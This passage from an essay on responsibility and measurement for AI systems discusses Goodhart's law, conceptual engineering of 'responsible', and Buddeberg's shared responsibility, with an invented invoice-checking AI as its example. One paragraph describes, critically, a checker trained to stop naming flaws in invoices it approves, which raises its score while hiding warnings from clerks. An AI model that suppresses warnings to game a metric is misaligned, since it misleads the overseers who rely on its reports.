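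Jacobs and Wallach also include the consequences of using a measure in their account of validity. Once money depends on a score, people have a reason to improve the score whether or not they take more care. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control.

The matched-invoice test for capacity is open to this. The invented checker had a reactivity of 0.67 because it rejected only 60 of the 90 false invoices whose flaws it named. Its supplier could train it not to name a flaw in any invoice it was about to approve. It would then name 60 flaws and reject all 60 of those invoices, raising its reactivity to 1.00 while approving the same invoices as before. The firm would be worse off, because the log would lose 30 warnings that a clerk might have read. An auditor who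 also looked at receptivity would see it fall from 0.90 to 0.60, but a customer who saw only reactivity would think the checker had improved.

Excuses can create bad incentives too. If a formula reduces blame when refusing an invoice takes a lot of work, a firm can protect its staff by demanding a ten-page report for every refusal. The formula would then assign the staff less blame, but they would probably refuse fewer false invoices.

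Trying to improve a score isn't always dishonest. A supplier that gets a better score by making its checker open the purchase order has made the checker more careful. An auditor could make cheating harder by keeping the test invoices secret and changing them often. That seems to conflict with Alexandrova's demand for openness, but schools reach a reasonable compromise by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam questions secret.

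### Changing what "responsible" means

If every measure depends on a choice of definition, we might do better to choose the definition deliberately. Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, argue that the dispute over the responsibility gap is partly about what "responsible" should mean, and in particular whether it should require control. Surveys of how people use the word won't settle this, because the current meaning may not be the best one. They suggest first asking what we need the concept for, and they list six functions:

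- keeping a moral record of people's conduct
- identifying who has to explain what happened
- teaching people moral norms and bringing them into the moral community
- deciding what treatment people deserve
- giving people an incentive to behave well
- deciding who should make up for a loss

These functions can pick out different people. If your neighbour's tree falls on your car in a storm, your neighbour might have to pay for the damage but have nothing to explain and deserve no blame. A measure designed to settle who owes compensation would therefore be a poor measure of who deserves blame, even if it worked perfectly for insurers.

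Himmelreich and Köhler use the six functions to compare two conceptions of responsibility. Matthias and Sparrow hold that responsibility requires strong control over the machine. Sven Nyholm thinks it can be enough to supervise the machine, update it and be able to stop it, much as a parent is responsible for a small child. Himmelreich and Köhler argue that Nyholm's conception performs all six functions at least about as well and leaves no responsibility gap.

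Himmelreich and Köhler's case is good for explanations, incentives and compensation. The manager who supervises the invoice checkers is well placed to explain what went wrong and have it fixed. But their case is weaker for desert. In one of their examples, an adult starts a bank robbery and lets a child do most of the work. If the child badly hurts a bystander, the adult deserves blame despite having little control over the child. In the other, someone presses a button on a machine that has a small chance of killing a person and has no other use. We readily blame both the adult and the person who pressed the button, but both did something wrong to begin with. The examples don't show that a manager who supervised the checkers carefully deserves blame for a payment that nobody could have foreseen. Himmelreich and Köhler reply that we might need to revise our idea of desert as well.

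That reply makes an old objection more pressing. In 1963 P. F. Strawson complained that when Rudolf Carnap replaced ordinary concepts with more precise ones, he changed the subject instead of solving the original problem. A government could, for example, bring its official poverty rate to zero by lowering the poverty line, without making anyone better off. Someone who wants to know whether anyone deserves blame for a death may similarly feel that defining "responsible" as "was supervising" changes the subject.

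Himmelreich and Köhler answer that many concepts are imprecise, so we can make them precise in different ways without changing the topic. For instance, people who disagree about whether democracy means majority rule or also requires social equality are still talking about democracy. Himmelreich and Köhler take this assumption from earlier work and don't try to defend it.

Deliberately revising the concept of responsibility is plausible when the new definition serves the same purpose as the old one. A definition based on supervision does this if people mainly wanted to know who should pay, but not if they wanted to know who deserved to suffer for what happened. In either case, somebody has to decide which of the concept's functions matter most, so the revised concept is no freer of value judgements than the one it replaces.

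### Responsibility for the rules

A checklist can show that a score depends on a firm's policy or on the law, but not whether that policy or law is good. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) argues that examining such norms is part of responsibility. On her account, being responsible means more than being the author of an act or liable for it. We also owe reasons to the people our actions affect, and they can question the norms behind those reasons. The manager can justify the false payment by saying the checkers followed the two-approval rule, but somebody may then ask why the firm had that rule.

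Buddeberg draws on Young's social connection model and on the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. Apel held that everyone who can take part in discussion shares a responsibility for discovering problems, debating them and making sure somebody is assigned to solve them. This shared responsibility comes before any person's responsibility for a particular task. It also applies to new laws. Buddeberg welcomes the EU's AI Act, but points out that it tries to balance fundamental rights against innovation, and that people still need to discuss which should have priority and where.

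One of her examples is annotators, who prepare data for AI systems. She cites *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, which describes their short contracts, extremely long hours and pay at or below subsistence level. Suppose a checker misread the false invoice because an exhausted annotator had mislabelled thousands of examples. A causal model could include the annotator and give them a high score, and the calculation might be correct. On Buddeberg's view, we would also have to ask whether the working hours were just and who profited from them.

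This questioning has no obvious stopping point. Buddeberg accepts that people often don't ask one another for reasons in everyday life, because nobody could cope if they always did. She also worries that a few large companies increasingly control the public discussion her proposal depends on.

An auditor can't quantify how good a justification is, but can check whether the annotators and suppliers had a way to challenge the rules, whether anyone answered their challenges, and whether a rule ever changed as a result. A firm could cheat on some of these checks too, for instance by sending every complainant the same letter.
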